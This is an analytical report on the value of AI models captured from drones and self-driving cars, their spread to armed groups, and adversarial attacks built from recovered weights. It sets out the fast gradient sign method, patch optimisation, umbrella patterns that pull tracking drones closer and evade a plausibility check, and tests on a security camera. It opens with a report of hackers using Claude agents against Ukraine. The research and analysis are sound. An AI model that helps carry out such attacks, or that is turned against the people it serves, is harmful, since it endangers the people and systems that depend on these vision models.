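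Some hackers evidently think drone vision software is worth stealing. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports on another case from Anthropic's investigation, in which hackers took a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent days recovering its architecture. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) says that Anthropic's identification of the group is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the United States and Britain attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. State hackers wouldn't spend days on something they thought they could download. But a development kit usually includes interfaces and documentation that a captured drone lacks, so it may be worth more than the network alone. The hackers may also have wanted to defeat the system rather than run it.

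CSIS's interview study likewise concludes that an adversary can copy drone hardware within weeks, and that encrypting the onboard AI software slows the adversary down considerably. That software includes navigation and flight control as well as the detector, so the claim is good evidence that the complete package is valuable, but not of how much the weights are worth alone.

### Self-driving cars

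The argument that a captured model has little value is weakest for cars. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that his drones' AI is very different from the kind that drives a Tesla. Besides finding objects, a driving model has to predict whether a cyclist will turn, choose a path and get this right for hours at a time, including in situations an ordinary driver meets once in a lifetime.

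Few companies can record enough of those situations. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software, and the company can collect recordings of unusual events from their cars. A new competitor starts with nothing comparable. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a fatal accident to show, with a given level of confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers:

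miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ human fatality rate per mile

The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. That figure is for testing, but training has the same difficulty, because a model learns little about events that its fleet almost never records.

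The spending is on a similar scale. General Motors had put more than 10 billion dollars into Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary, when it stopped funding the service in December 2024. Most of that money went to things other than model weights, including cars, staff and operations. But a company that spent so much and still gave up would presumably have paid a lot for a better model. A captured driving model could therefore give whoever recovers it a real advantage they wouldn't otherwise have.

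Some publicly available models are partial substitutes for a recovered driving model. Anyone can download the software and weights of openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the American company comma.ai that works in hundreds of car models. In January 2026 Nvidia released the weights of Alpamayo 1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that car makers can adapt. Openpilot needs an attentive driver, and Alpamayo is a starting point for development, so neither replaces the model in a working robotaxi.

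Openpilot's driving model is also portable because it runs on a device with its own cameras and computer, which Comma.ai sells and the owner mounts behind the windscreen. The network gets pictures from much the same cameras in every car, and only the connection to the steering and brakes has to change. A thief with another company's weights has no such device. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi has 13 cameras, four lidars (which measure distance with laser light) and six radars. Its network would be of little direct use in a car built like a Tesla, which drives with cameras alone. Waymo itself had to test its software again when it changed the sensors from the fifth generation, which had 29 cameras and five lidars.

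Even if a rival copied the whole sensor arrangement, its car would brake and steer differently, so the original's safety record would be weak evidence of the new combination's safety. The rival would have to repeat much of the testing, on public roads and in front of regulators. It would also risk a lawsuit. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo shares worth about 245 million dollars to settle claims that Uber had benefited from stolen self-driving secrets.

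A more practical use is a form of distillation, in which the rival runs its own recordings through the stolen network, adjusts for the different cameras as well as it can, and trains a new model to imitate the outputs. This could save a great deal of labelling, and perhaps some failed experiments. But it helps most if the rival already has cars on the road and a large store of recordings, so the companies best able to use a captured driving model are those already some way towards building their own.

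The need for continual retraining further reduces the thief's gain. Roads and traffic rules differ between countries, and fleets keep encountering new situations. The owner can record these situations and send out an improved model, while the thief has to find and correct the same errors alone or capture another car.

The cost of replacing an embedded model depends mostly on the data behind it:

| Embedded model | Best substitute | Cost to replace |
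|---|---|---|
| Tracker that follows a shape the operator has chosen | Public software or a cheap commercial module | Very low |
| Detector for people, cars or buildings | Open-weight detector, lightly retrained | Low |
| Detector for particular military equipment | Open-weight detector retrained on labelled combat footage | Moderate for an army at war, high for a country without footage |
| Driver assistance | Openpilot or another adapted open-weight model | Moderate |
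| Driverless operation | No public equivalent | Very high |

These ratings are judgements, and they exclude robots that carry general-purpose models. They also describe the cost of replacing a model, which can be much higher than the gain from stealing it. Someone who recovers the network from a robotaxi might save years of research on the model, but would still have to pay for sensors, testing and a fleet to keep the network up to date.

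## Spread to armed groups and criminals

A captured detector might matter much more to many armed groups than to an army, which usually has other ways to get one. These groups have no drone industry, no labelled footage and nobody who could train a detector. It could also spread to many of them, since the owner can't recall the file and every group that gets it can pass on copies. In the worst case, one careless loss by an army would eventually allow dozens of groups to launch drones that choose their own targets.

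*AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) argues more broadly that AI, together with better robots and sensors, will let ever-smaller groups use targeted violence from a distance. Whether captured models add to this depends on what a group needs besides the model file and whether it wants autonomous targeting.

### How a drone finds its target

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and apply force to targets without further human intervention, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use*, an article from the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, uses "autonomous" more loosely, applying it to drones that follow satellite-navigation waypoints a person has entered. Such a drone doesn't need a vision model.

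| What finds the target | Example | Model needed on board |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot watching live video | Small attack drones of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon | None |
| Coordinates entered before launch | The standard Shahed, which Iran also supplies to the Houthis in Yemen | None |
| Software following an object that a pilot has marked | Common homing aids on both sides in Ukraine | Tracker |
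| Software looking for objects of a listed type | The Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia | Detector |

Only software that searches for a listed type of object and then attacks it fits the Red Cross definition. According to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, both armies now routinely use software that follows an object a pilot has marked. A report that a group has "AI drones" could easily refer only to this tracking software.

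### Capture by the group itself

Most armed groups get their drones by means other than battlefield capture. In the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), governments most often reported that armed groups acquired drones through commercial purchase, smuggling and home manufacture. They least often reported losses from authorised owners, which include both theft and capture. Only 21 states answered the questions on acquisition, and the consultations took place in 2022 and 2023, before drones with onboard detectors were common.

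Armed groups learn from the machines they capture. *On the Horizon*, a March 2025 article that the terrorism researcher Don Rassler co-wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center, gives several examples. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in 2024, based its long-range attack drones partly on Iranian and Russian ones that had failed to explode. Hamas probably learned from Israeli drones that crashed in Palestinian territory. In 1997 Hezbollah reportedly intercepted unprotected video from Israeli drones and used it to prepare an ambush that killed 12 soldiers.

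These groups copied an aircraft's shape and construction or watched its video. The article doesn't report any of them copying a neural network. To do so, a group would have to be fighting an army that uses such drones, recover one with readable storage and have a programmer who could understand the files. Like an army that captures its enemy's model, the group would then have a detector trained to find its own side.

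### Transfer from a state

A state sponsor can give an armed group everything the model file lacks. Iran has given the Houthis components, designs and training, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that the Houthi version of the Shahed-136 can fly 2,500 kilometres. HTS already had its own drone unit when, according to reports cited in *On the Horizon*, Ukrainian intelligence sent it about 150 small attack drones and around 20 experienced operators in late 2024.

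Sponsors with this much to offer rarely need a captured model, since they can adapt a free one or provide their own. A captured model might make it easier for them to deny involvement, because investigators who recovered the drone would find another country's software on it. This is speculation, and no known case supports it.

The 2026 CSIS brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that sponsors of armed groups generally prefer deniable actions that avoid direct confrontation with stronger states. Sponsors may also hold back advanced AI because a group could develop abilities they didn't foresee. This concern seems especially strong for autonomous targeting, because a drone that picks its own target may hit something the sponsor wanted to spare.

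A sponsor also can't be sure where the weapons it supplies will end up. In June 2024, US intelligence assessed that the Houthis were discussing weapons supplies with al-Shabaab, an al-Qaeda affiliate in Somalia. If Iran gives the Houthis 100 finished drones, they can pass on at most 100, but if it gives them software that runs on a computer anyone can buy, limiting shipments no longer limits how many copies they can pass on. A cautious sponsor would therefore encrypt the software or keep it to itself, but a careless one could spread it much further than it intended.

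### Leaks and sales online

Sending the weights file over the internet is the easiest way to spread it, but gives the recipient the least help. Supporters of Islamic State already share information about small attack drones on the messaging service Telegram. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, says that manuals terrorist groups distribute online have made it easier for lone attackers to use drones. A weights file alone is much less helpful than a manual, because it comes without instructions or the software around it.

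A buyer would also have trouble checking that a detector came from a military drone and works well, because that requires suitable footage and the right software. A dishonest seller could therefore rename a free detector and charge for it.

A leak of everything on the drone's drive would be more serious than a leak of the weights alone, because it would include the flight and camera programs, which could probably run on another computer of the same type. However, the stored terrain images would show the wrong country, and the flight settings would suit only a similar aircraft. No such leak or sale from a captured weapon seems to have become public.

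### The record up to late 2026

Armed groups now use drones widely. *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use* cites Håvard Haugstvedt's count of 1,122 incidents involving non-state armed drones between 2006 and 2023, including 265 in 2023. The United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism cites an estimate that 65 criminal, insurgent or terrorist organisations have obtained drones, armed or unarmed. But neither these sources nor the more recent accounts below confirm that a non-state group has used a drone that chose its own target with an onboard model.

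Hezbollah is the most informative case because its state sponsor, long experience with drones and technically advanced enemy gave it as much reason as any group to adopt autonomous targeting. The Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) describes Hezbollah's campaign against Israeli forces between March and June 2026. Hezbollah first sent a drone to look for targets. A commander then approved the strike, and a pilot flew a first-person view (FPV) attack drone, steering by its live video. FPV drones caused most of the Israeli military deaths in Lebanon between the April ceasefire and mid-June.

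Most of Hezbollah's recent strikes used fibre-optic drones, which radio jamming doesn't affect. Jamming is a main reason Ukraine and Russia put homing software on their drones, so Hezbollah has solved much the same problem without an onboard AI model.

The African cases also seem to involve ordinary drones. Lawfare reports that Islamic State's West Africa Province attacked Nigerian military bases with four drones modified to carry improvised grenades, and that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel has used drones in a sustained campaign in Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo. A January 2025 claim that Islamic State in Somalia had acquired a significant number of Evo Max 4T drones is closer to onboard AI, because this Chinese commercial model reportedly has some autonomous features. *On the Horizon* attributes the claim to online reports and photographs. Even if it is true, such features on a commercial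 drone normally help with navigation and filming, and don't select targets.

A UN report published in 2021 said that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, was among the weapons used to attack retreating fighters in Libya. The case is often described as the first autonomous attack, but in Mind Of The Geek's *Libyan fighters attacked by potentially unaided drone, UN says*, the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn says the report implies but never states that the drone selected its target autonomously. Even if it did, this would hardly count as non-state use, because the forces that used the drone were fighting for Libya's internationally recognised government.

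Public evidence of autonomous targeting is recent and limited, even for states. Apart from the Russian drones, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026) mentions a single Ukrainian experiment about two years earlier, in which fully autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers. That account comes from one official quoted by New Scientist. Armed groups probably don't have a longer record than the Russian and Ukrainian armies, which have invested most in the technology.

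By contrast, there are many warnings, but these are forecasts and shouldn't be counted as cases. Governments told the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism that they were worried about AI improving the targeting of drones used by non-state groups. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) reported similar concerns in September.

An armed or criminal group could have tried a homing module without anyone reporting it. Ukrainian specialists had to take the Molniyas apart to recognise them as autonomous, and few armies in the Sahel or police forces in Latin America are likely to examine every drone so closely. A sustained campaign would be much harder to miss, however.

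Criminal organisations have less use for autonomous targeting than armies do. *On the Horizon* notes that cartels are flying more drones along the southern border of the United States. Smugglers mostly need a drone to reach a place, and coordinates are enough for that. A gang that wants to kill a particular rival needs to distinguish that person from anyone else in the street. A pilot with a video link may be able to do this, but a detector that only outputs "person" can't.

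### What a group could use instead

A group that did want onboard vision could probably get it more easily by buying it. The Jetson modules in the Russian drones are consumer products. TechRadar points out that such a chip can pass through several resellers before it reaches its final buyer, and that export controls were designed around large defence contracts that officials can trace. Russia needs enough modules for mass production, so its purchases may form a detectable pattern. An armed group might need only ten, and an order that small is hard to distinguish from one placed by a university robotics club.

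*On the Horizon* reports that one part of Islamic State's supply network obtained technology from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and that one front company handled over 500,000 dollars in drone-related transactions in the first half of 2016. That sum would buy about 2,000 Jetson modules at today's lowest retail price of 249 dollars. A group with a fraction of that budget could afford the computers for a small autonomous drone programme.

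Armed groups and criminals can also get the software. CSIS notes that terrorists could use existing image-analysis libraries to identify targets without satellite navigation, and the open-weight detectors described earlier recognise people and vehicles. Many commercial camera drones can already follow a car or cyclist that the user selects on the screen. This function can make surveillance easier, but it is a poor substitute for a weapon's homing software because manufacturers design it to keep a safe distance and avoid collisions.

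Homing modules made for the war in Ukraine, such as The Fourth Law's, are a closer substitute. If many of them left the country after a ceasefire, armed groups could get them through the same smugglers who sell them rifles. Governments can at least intercept some of these goods. In August 2024, Yemeni forces stopped a boat carrying hundreds of commercial drones to the Houthis. Ynetnews cites a report that Lebanon's army seized a shipment of 5,000 drones, although dozens of other shipments reached Hezbollah.

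### The value of a complete package

The comparison with free detectors may understate how much a captured weapon helps a weak group. Someone still has to connect a free detector to a camera and flight controls, test it and fix what goes wrong. A state has engineers for this, but a group of fifty fighters may have none. A module that another army has already integrated and tested would save the group the work it is least able to do.

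A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attack with a self-targeting drone requires a drone, a way to arm it, a detector and someone who can make them work together. A group's chances of obtaining these are 90%, 30%, 80% and 20%. If the chances are independent, the group gets all four with a probability of

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4.3%

Capturing a detector raises the chance of having a working one from 80% to 100%, but this lifts the overall chance of success only from 4.3% to 5.4%. A complete package that also raises the chance of making all the parts work together from 20% to 80% lifts the overall chance to 21.6%, five times the original figure. A state that could already do everything else, and had a 90% chance of making the parts work together, would gain at most 10 percentage points from the same package.

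These figures are invented, and assuming independence makes the package look more useful than it would be. A group that can arm a drone is also more likely to have somebody who can program one, so the package would save less for the groups able to use it. But the basic argument is sound, so the counterfactual gain from a captured weapon can be larger for a militia than for the state that lost it.

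The limits on reusing a module also matter less to a small group. A single captured module is no help to an army that launches thousands of drones, but a small group may want only one successful attack. But the group can't ask the manufacturer for help or practise much with its only copy, and it may not notice that the module works badly on a different aircraft until the drone crashes.

A captured working module would help a weak group most, but the group would have to smuggle it like any other weapon. The weights would help much less, though the group could copy them without limit. A full copy of an unencrypted drive lies somewhere in between, and is the most plausible way for capture to spread autonomous targeting widely. Each recipient would still need compatible hardware and someone able to adapt the software.

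### Which shortage matters most

For individuals, explosives seem to be the main obstacle. *On the Horizon* calls arming commercial drones a key hurdle for them and a point at which investigators can catch them. A captured detector doesn't help them arm a drone.

Established groups can often arm their drones, but find it hard to sustain this in large numbers. Islamic State carried out 60 to 100 drone bombings a month at its peak in the spring of 2016. It controlled cities with workshops and universities, recruited people with technical training and had suppliers abroad. The article concludes that groups without territory, resilient supply chains or a state sponsor will struggle to sustain such a campaign, although they could save up drones for a single large attack.

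Hezbollah's main difficulties with drones in 2026 were coordination and experience. It reportedly had at least 90 drone operators in southern Lebanon. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the number of operators may limit Hezbollah's strikes for now, but not for long, since a Ukrainian drone operator needs only three to five weeks of training. Hezbollah had more trouble coordinating its operators with ground troops, which better vision software wouldn't solve.

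Neither analysis treats the lack of a vision model as a main constraint. Demand for one may also be low. According to CSIS, terrorist groups tend to avoid unproven technology because failure wastes scarce resources and can expose their members. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

Hezbollah has fought a damaging drone campaign without onboard AI, which is fairly strong evidence that armed groups can do so but much weaker evidence of what they will want next. Terrorist drone use has tended to stay much the same for years and then change quickly, as it did when Islamic State began arming commercial drones on a large scale. Rassler and his co-author expected the war in Ukraine to trigger another such change. Hezbollah's turn to fast, video-guided drones fits their forecast, but their prediction of AI-assisted targeting remains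 unconfirmed.

Better defences could change what armed groups need. Israel is testing systems to intercept fibre-optic drones. If the systems work well, Hezbollah will have more reason to want drones that can attack without a pilot, and Iran may be able to provide them.

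## Using a recovered model to design countermeasures

An army that captures an enemy drone gets a detector trained to find the army's own vehicles. The detector is a poor choice for the army's own drones, but it is the best model for learning how to hide from the enemy's. Engineers can show it pictures of their trucks, change the paint or netting, and check whether it still finds them. If they have the model's weights, they can also calculate which changes are likely to work.

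*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, is an early argument for taking this risk seriously. Marcus Comiter, then a doctoral student in computer science, expected that armies in future wars would routinely lose equipment with AI models on board. He thought it would be "relatively easy" for whoever obtained a model to work backwards to patterns that fool it.

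Comiter argued that the damage would extend beyond machines of the same type. Military datasets are expensive to collect and label, so the armed services have reason to reuse data and models across many systems. An enemy who took apart one drone might gain an advantage against a ground robot trained on the same images. Comiter wanted organisations to map which of their systems share data or models, so that after a loss they would know immediately which others were exposed.

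His argument depends on two assumptions: that the new owner can read the model, and that reading it makes an attack much more effective. Captured machines vary widely in how readable their models are. Several experiments are relevant to the second assumption, but their results differ a lot.

### What a sealed device gives away

A captor who can't read the weights may still benefit from the device. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a US Army Cyber Institute presentation (Bastian, 2022), distinguishes two kinds of attacker that many researchers call black-box. Bastian uses that term only for attackers who can give the model inputs and observe its outputs. He uses "hidden box" for cases where attackers have no access and can only make assumptions about how the enemy trained the model.

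Bastian puts a captured but hardened device in the black-box group, along with online services that accept repeated queries. Hardening can keep the weights secret, but the device still has to process whatever its camera records, so a working encrypted drone is useful to its captor.

An attacker who has captured a sealed drone can test a pattern before relying on it, but one with only assumptions has to use the pattern in the field to learn whether it works.

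The boundary between black-box and white-box access is sometimes blurry. Bastian counts decompiling a model's program and identifying its open-source parts as routes to white-box access. If the V2U runs YOLOv5, as Bondar reports, Ukrainian engineers can download its architecture and a standard set of weights without capturing anything. They would lack only the changes the Russian developers made in further training. Those changes could matter a great deal or very little, depending on how long the developers trained the model and on which images.

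### How the weights lead to an attack

In training, a program leaves the pictures as they are and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error. An attacker can do the reverse, leaving the weights as they are and adjusting the picture to increase the error. The simplest way of doing this, the fast gradient sign method, dates from 2014 and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of brightness values, x′ is the altered picture, and L is the network's error on the picture. The gradient, ∇ₓL, contains one number for each brightness value, which is how quickly the error would grow if that value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, and ε sets the size of the change, so every value moves by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error.

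If a picture has just three values, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, and the gradient is 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, then with ε = 0.02 the new values are 0.52, 0.18 and 0.82. The error grows by about 0.02 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.012. This increase is very small, but a real picture has many more values, and their effects add up.

Random changes of the same size are much less effective because their effects mostly cancel out. If a picture has n values that all affect the error equally strongly, the gradient step increases the error by n units, while a random change typically moves it by only √n. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072 and √n is about 55. Changes calculated from the gradient can therefore fool a network even when a person would hardly notice them, while ordinary camera noise of the same strength usually does no harm.

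An army can't edit the pixels inside an enemy's camera, so it has to change something in front of it. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that makes a vision model miss or misjudge an object. The camera may view it from many angles and distances and in different light, so the designer looks for a pattern that works on average:

choose A to minimise the average, over many views v, of L(f(v(A)))

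A is the pattern, v(A) is a simulated camera image of the scene with the pattern in it, and f is the network. L now measures how far the network's output is from the one the attacker wants, such as no box around the truck. A computer repeatedly calculates the gradient for a batch of simulated views and adjusts the pattern's colours slightly. The result is usually a compromise that works less well from any one angle than a pattern made for that angle alone.

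Someone with the model's weights can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each of the 1.2 million values in a detector's frame would affect the output. This is a single calculation that takes about as long as running the network a few times. Someone with only a sealed device could change one value at a time and record the new confidence score, which would take more than 11 hours for one picture at 30 frames a second. Better search methods need far fewer queries, but they still need scores. If the device reveals only a label, most small changes have no visible effect.

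An attacker without the weights can train a proxy, a different network that does the same job, and calculate the gradient on that. The resulting attack often fools the real target too (it "transfers"), because networks trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features.

### What the weights added in RAND's test

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, measured on a small scale how much better an attack works with the weights than with a proxy. The researchers varied how much the attacker knew about the defender's network. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. The defender's network labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

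The attacker used the fast gradient sign method on 10,000 pictures that the network had never processed, and could change every pixel. When the attacker lacked the weights, the researchers trained a proxy network for the attacker to use. If the attacker didn't know the architecture either, the proxy had a different architecture from the target's.

| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
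|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

The attacker with neither the training data nor the architecture achieved 85% of the effect possible with the weights. The weights added 10 points for that attacker, but only 2 points for one who already had both. The one-point gap between knowing the architecture and having the data probably means nothing, since retraining the same network from a different random start could easily change the result by that much.

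A ten-point difference in accuracy can still matter to someone who needs the attack to work every time. Without an attack, the network labelled 73 of every 100 pictures correctly. If we assume that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, it failed on 8 of those 73 (11%) when the attacker had the weights and on 18 (25%) when the attacker didn't. If a vehicle had to get past three such networks and their errors were independent, it would succeed 71% of the time with the better attack and 43% with the weaker one. Zhang and colleagues considered accuracies of 8% and 18% both low enough to disrupt military operations, so the defender has a serious problem in either case.

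The results support only part of Comiter's argument about shared data. An attacker who had the defender's training data, with or without the architecture, reduced accuracy by 57 to 63 points, so the loss of one system does endanger others trained on the same pictures. But an attacker with neither the data nor the architecture still reduced it by 55 points, so losing the data added 2 to 8 points to the drop.

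These figures are a poor guide to a modern drone. The pictures were tiny, and the simple network only had to give each one a single label, whereas a detector also has to find objects in a large scene. The report is also inconsistent about how simple the network was. The main text describes 64 hidden layers and an endnote describes a three-layer network, so it is hard to know how far off the attacker's guess of 32 layers was.

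The researchers suspected that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that networks trained on it all turn out similar, which would make proxies look unusually good. They repeated the test without inside knowledge after blurring the proxy's training pictures to imitate an attacker with a different sensor. The defender's accuracy fell to 20%, compared with 18% without blurring. The difference is small, but blurring is a milder change than switching to another camera, country and season.

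The experiment probably also understates the value of having the weights, because its attack used only one gradient step. An attacker with the weights can repeat that step hundreds of times to exploit the network's particular weaknesses, while repeating it on a proxy can exploit weaknesses that the real target doesn't share.

Bastian reports a similar test on larger face-recognition networks, also using the fast gradient sign method. The attacker's proxy had a different architecture from the target (DenseNet121 instead of ResNet50), and the two were trained on separate parts of the same collection of faces. Across 100,000 pairs of pictures, attacks designed on the proxy substantially worsened the target's performance. This shows that transfer isn't limited to very small networks, but the attacker's data came from the same source as the defender's, which would rarely be the case for an army.

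Neither test gave the attacker a captured device. In Bastian's terms, even RAND's "black-box" attacker had hidden-box access, because it never queried the target. An attacker who captured a sealed drone could train a better proxy on its outputs, which is a form of distillation, and could discard patterns that failed on the real device. In RAND's setting, that attacker would presumably have done better than 55 points and no better than 65. Capturing a sealed device would therefore have added at most 10 points, and breaking its encryption would have added at most the remainder of those 10 points.

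Zhang and colleagues nevertheless advised the US Department of Defense to protect weights and training data first. Their advice makes sense if the gap is larger on real systems, and they recommended that the department repeat the test on the models it uses. They were also sceptical of such attacks in general, because their printed patches worked much less reliably outdoors than on a computer.

### An umbrella that pulls drones closer

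The weights made a much bigger difference in a newer test with drones that follow people. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Irvine paper accepted for a security conference in February 2026, describes umbrellas printed with calculated patterns. When the user opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, the drone flies closer.

The attack exploits the way such drones keep their distance. When tracking starts, the software stores a picture of the person, and in each new frame it draws a box around the best match. If the box becomes smaller, the control program treats this as a sign that the person is moving away and flies the drone forward. The pattern makes the tracker put its box around a small part of the umbrella. The drone should then stop at a distance of

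d = λ · r · d₀

where d₀ is the starting distance, r is the width of the box as a fraction of the umbrella's width, and λ is the umbrella's width divided by the person's. Suppose a drone starts 12 metres away, the umbrella looks as wide as the person, and the box covers a quarter of its width. The drone approaches to 1 × 0.25 × 12 = 3 metres.

The researchers chose three distances as goals. A net gun can catch a drone at 9 metres, a projector can interfere with its cameras at 6 metres, and at half a metre the drone hits the umbrella or the user can knock it down. They point out that a defender can take apart a drone caught this way. A countermeasure designed with one recovered model could therefore help defenders recover another model.

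To find the patterns, the researchers simulated the umbrella at slightly different angles and in different light, as in the patch formula above. An improved version also simulated the drone's approach, so that the pattern would keep shrinking the box as the drone got closer.

When the team had the trackers' weights, its umbrellas drew the drone to within 9 metres in every trial. Five of the six combinations of tracker and pattern also drew it to within 6 metres every time, and the sixth did so in 86% of trials. The improved patterns, which the team tested on two trackers, brought the drone to crashing distance in every trial, while the simpler ones never did.

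These results are less impressive than "100%" sounds. For safety, a researcher carried the drone by hand and walked forward until the box returned to its original size. The trials used the same location and person as the training videos. They started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, so some met the 9-metre goal before anyone opened the umbrella. The crash results are better evidence because no trial started near half a metre.

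The team then tested the umbrellas on three commercially available drones without knowing the weights of their AI models. Each drone made ten flights. Only one umbrella worked on all three drones.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 metres | Within 6 metres | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 metres | not applicable | not applicable | 60% |
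| HoverAir X1 | about 2 metres | not applicable | not applicable | 80% |

These were real flights, so in that respect they are stronger evidence than the hand-carried trials. But there were only ten, and six successes out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. The two small drones also started so close that their software had little room for error, and the researchers suspect that these drones lack safety checks that the DJI Mini has.

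The flights show that an attack can work without the weights, but the team never had those drones' weights, so the flights can't show how much they would have helped. A computer test on four open trackers allows that comparison. Its score is the share of video frames in which the pattern produces a small, confident box inside the umbrella, averaged over lenient and strict definitions of "small" and "confident". A pattern that always halved the box could score about 50%, so a modest score can still mean a useful attack.

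| Experiment | Calculated on the target | Transferred from another model | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, fall in accuracy | 65 points | 55 points | 85% |
| Xie and colleagues, simpler pattern | 33.9% | 13.1% | 39% |
| Xie and colleagues, improved pattern | 53.6% | 4.0% | 7% |

The pattern that worked best on its target tracker barely worked on others. This fits the suspicion that RAND's one-step attack hid much of the weights' value. The tasks also differ. An attacker can spoil a CIFAR-10 label with any of nine wrong answers, but pulling a drone closer requires making the tracker repeat a specific mistake in frame after frame, which takes much more precise knowledge.

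Someone without the weights could use an ordinary photograph instead of a proxy. Xie and colleagues tested an umbrella printed with a photograph of the tracked person. Anyone can print one, although the researchers chose the size of the figure by trying different sizes on the trackers. The photograph scored 36.0%, slightly more than the simpler calculated pattern and 18 points less than the improved one. With an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar place, the photograph scored only 12.6% and the improved pattern 34.0%. Having the weights therefore added about 20 points, which is enough to matter but much less than the gain over a transferred pattern.

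The one umbrella that worked on the commercial drones also shows what looks like a standing person. It was computed using an open tracker, but it resembles the photograph much more than the abstract patterns that worked best when the attacker had the weights. An attacker without the weights probably does best by showing the model something it was trained to recognize, which takes little or no computation.

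The weights can also help an attacker evade defences, and a photograph can't replace them for this purpose. Some defences check whether a tracker's boxes change plausibly from frame to frame. One such check flagged 61% of the original patterns, but only 3% after the researchers included the check in their calculation, and the attack lost little strength. Someone who recovers all the software from a captured drone could account for its checks in the same way. With only a proxy, they might not know the checks existed.

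The umbrella would be a poor defence against an attack drone because it draws the drone closer. It is better suited for use against surveillance drones that follow a person at a distance. The experiment is more relevant to weapons as a measure of how precise a countermeasure can be when its designer has the weights, since the homing aids used by both sides in Ukraine also follow an object from frame to frame. But the experiment tested trackers, and a detector that searches a whole scene for listed objects may respond differently.

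The study also shows that capture is often unnecessary. Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker buys a drone of the same model and reverse-engineers it. Comiter likewise expected criminals to buy a self-driving car in order to attack other cars of that type. If a product is on open sale, the only advantage of capturing one is that it may be cheaper than buying it. Capture is more useful for weapons like the V2U, which the enemy can't buy.

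### Testing on the device itself

*AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) covers every step from buying a device to trying out an attack. It examines several models of the Wyze Cam, an inexpensive home security camera that alerts its owner when it detects a person. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products and therefore benefits from publicity about such weaknesses, but their conclusions were fairly modest.

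The researchers gained full control of the camera and found the person detector inside one of its program files. One camera also held several other networks, with file names that referred to faces, vehicles and number plates. The camera kept working normally after the researchers deleted these networks, so it apparently didn't need them. An engineer who copied the first network found on a captured weapon could therefore spend months designing camouflage against a model that the weapon doesn't run.

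The detector's file was of limited use by itself because it was in a manufacturer's own format and needed a special chip that the team couldn't emulate on an ordinary computer. They therefore used the camera as a test bench, sending it pictures of their choice and recording the labels, bounding boxes and confidence scores it returned. This is the kind of access Bastian attributes to someone with a hardened device, although the team had to break into the camera to get the scores.

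The camera sends an alert only if the score for "person" is above 0.5. The team tried ordinary pictures of other objects and kept the ones that lowered this score the most. Then they printed some and held them in front of the camera.

| Picture held in front of the person | Score for "person" | Score for the pictured object | Score for "person" with the picture masked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | no detection | 0.87 | 0.82 |
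| Dog | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The last column helps rule out the possibility that the camera missed the person simply because part of the body was covered. When the researchers digitally masked the printed picture, the camera detected the person again, even though that part of the body was still hidden. The car and the dog themselves must therefore have caused the failure.

The effect was real, but it depended on the picture's distance and angle, and the researchers concluded that their printed pictures were not suitable for realistic attacks. SC Media (2024) gave a more alarming impression, reporting from the hackers' conference DEF CON that an adversary could manipulate a compromised camera to mistake an intruder for a dog or an object. But an intruder who already controls the camera doesn't need a printed picture, because the team showed that they could change the camera's settings so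 that it labelled a person as a package.

The published tests did not use the weights to calculate a pattern, so they provide little evidence of how well a white-box attack on this camera would work. They are better evidence of how useful a test bench is to people without much expertise in machine learning, because once the bench works, the user only has to hold something up and read a number.

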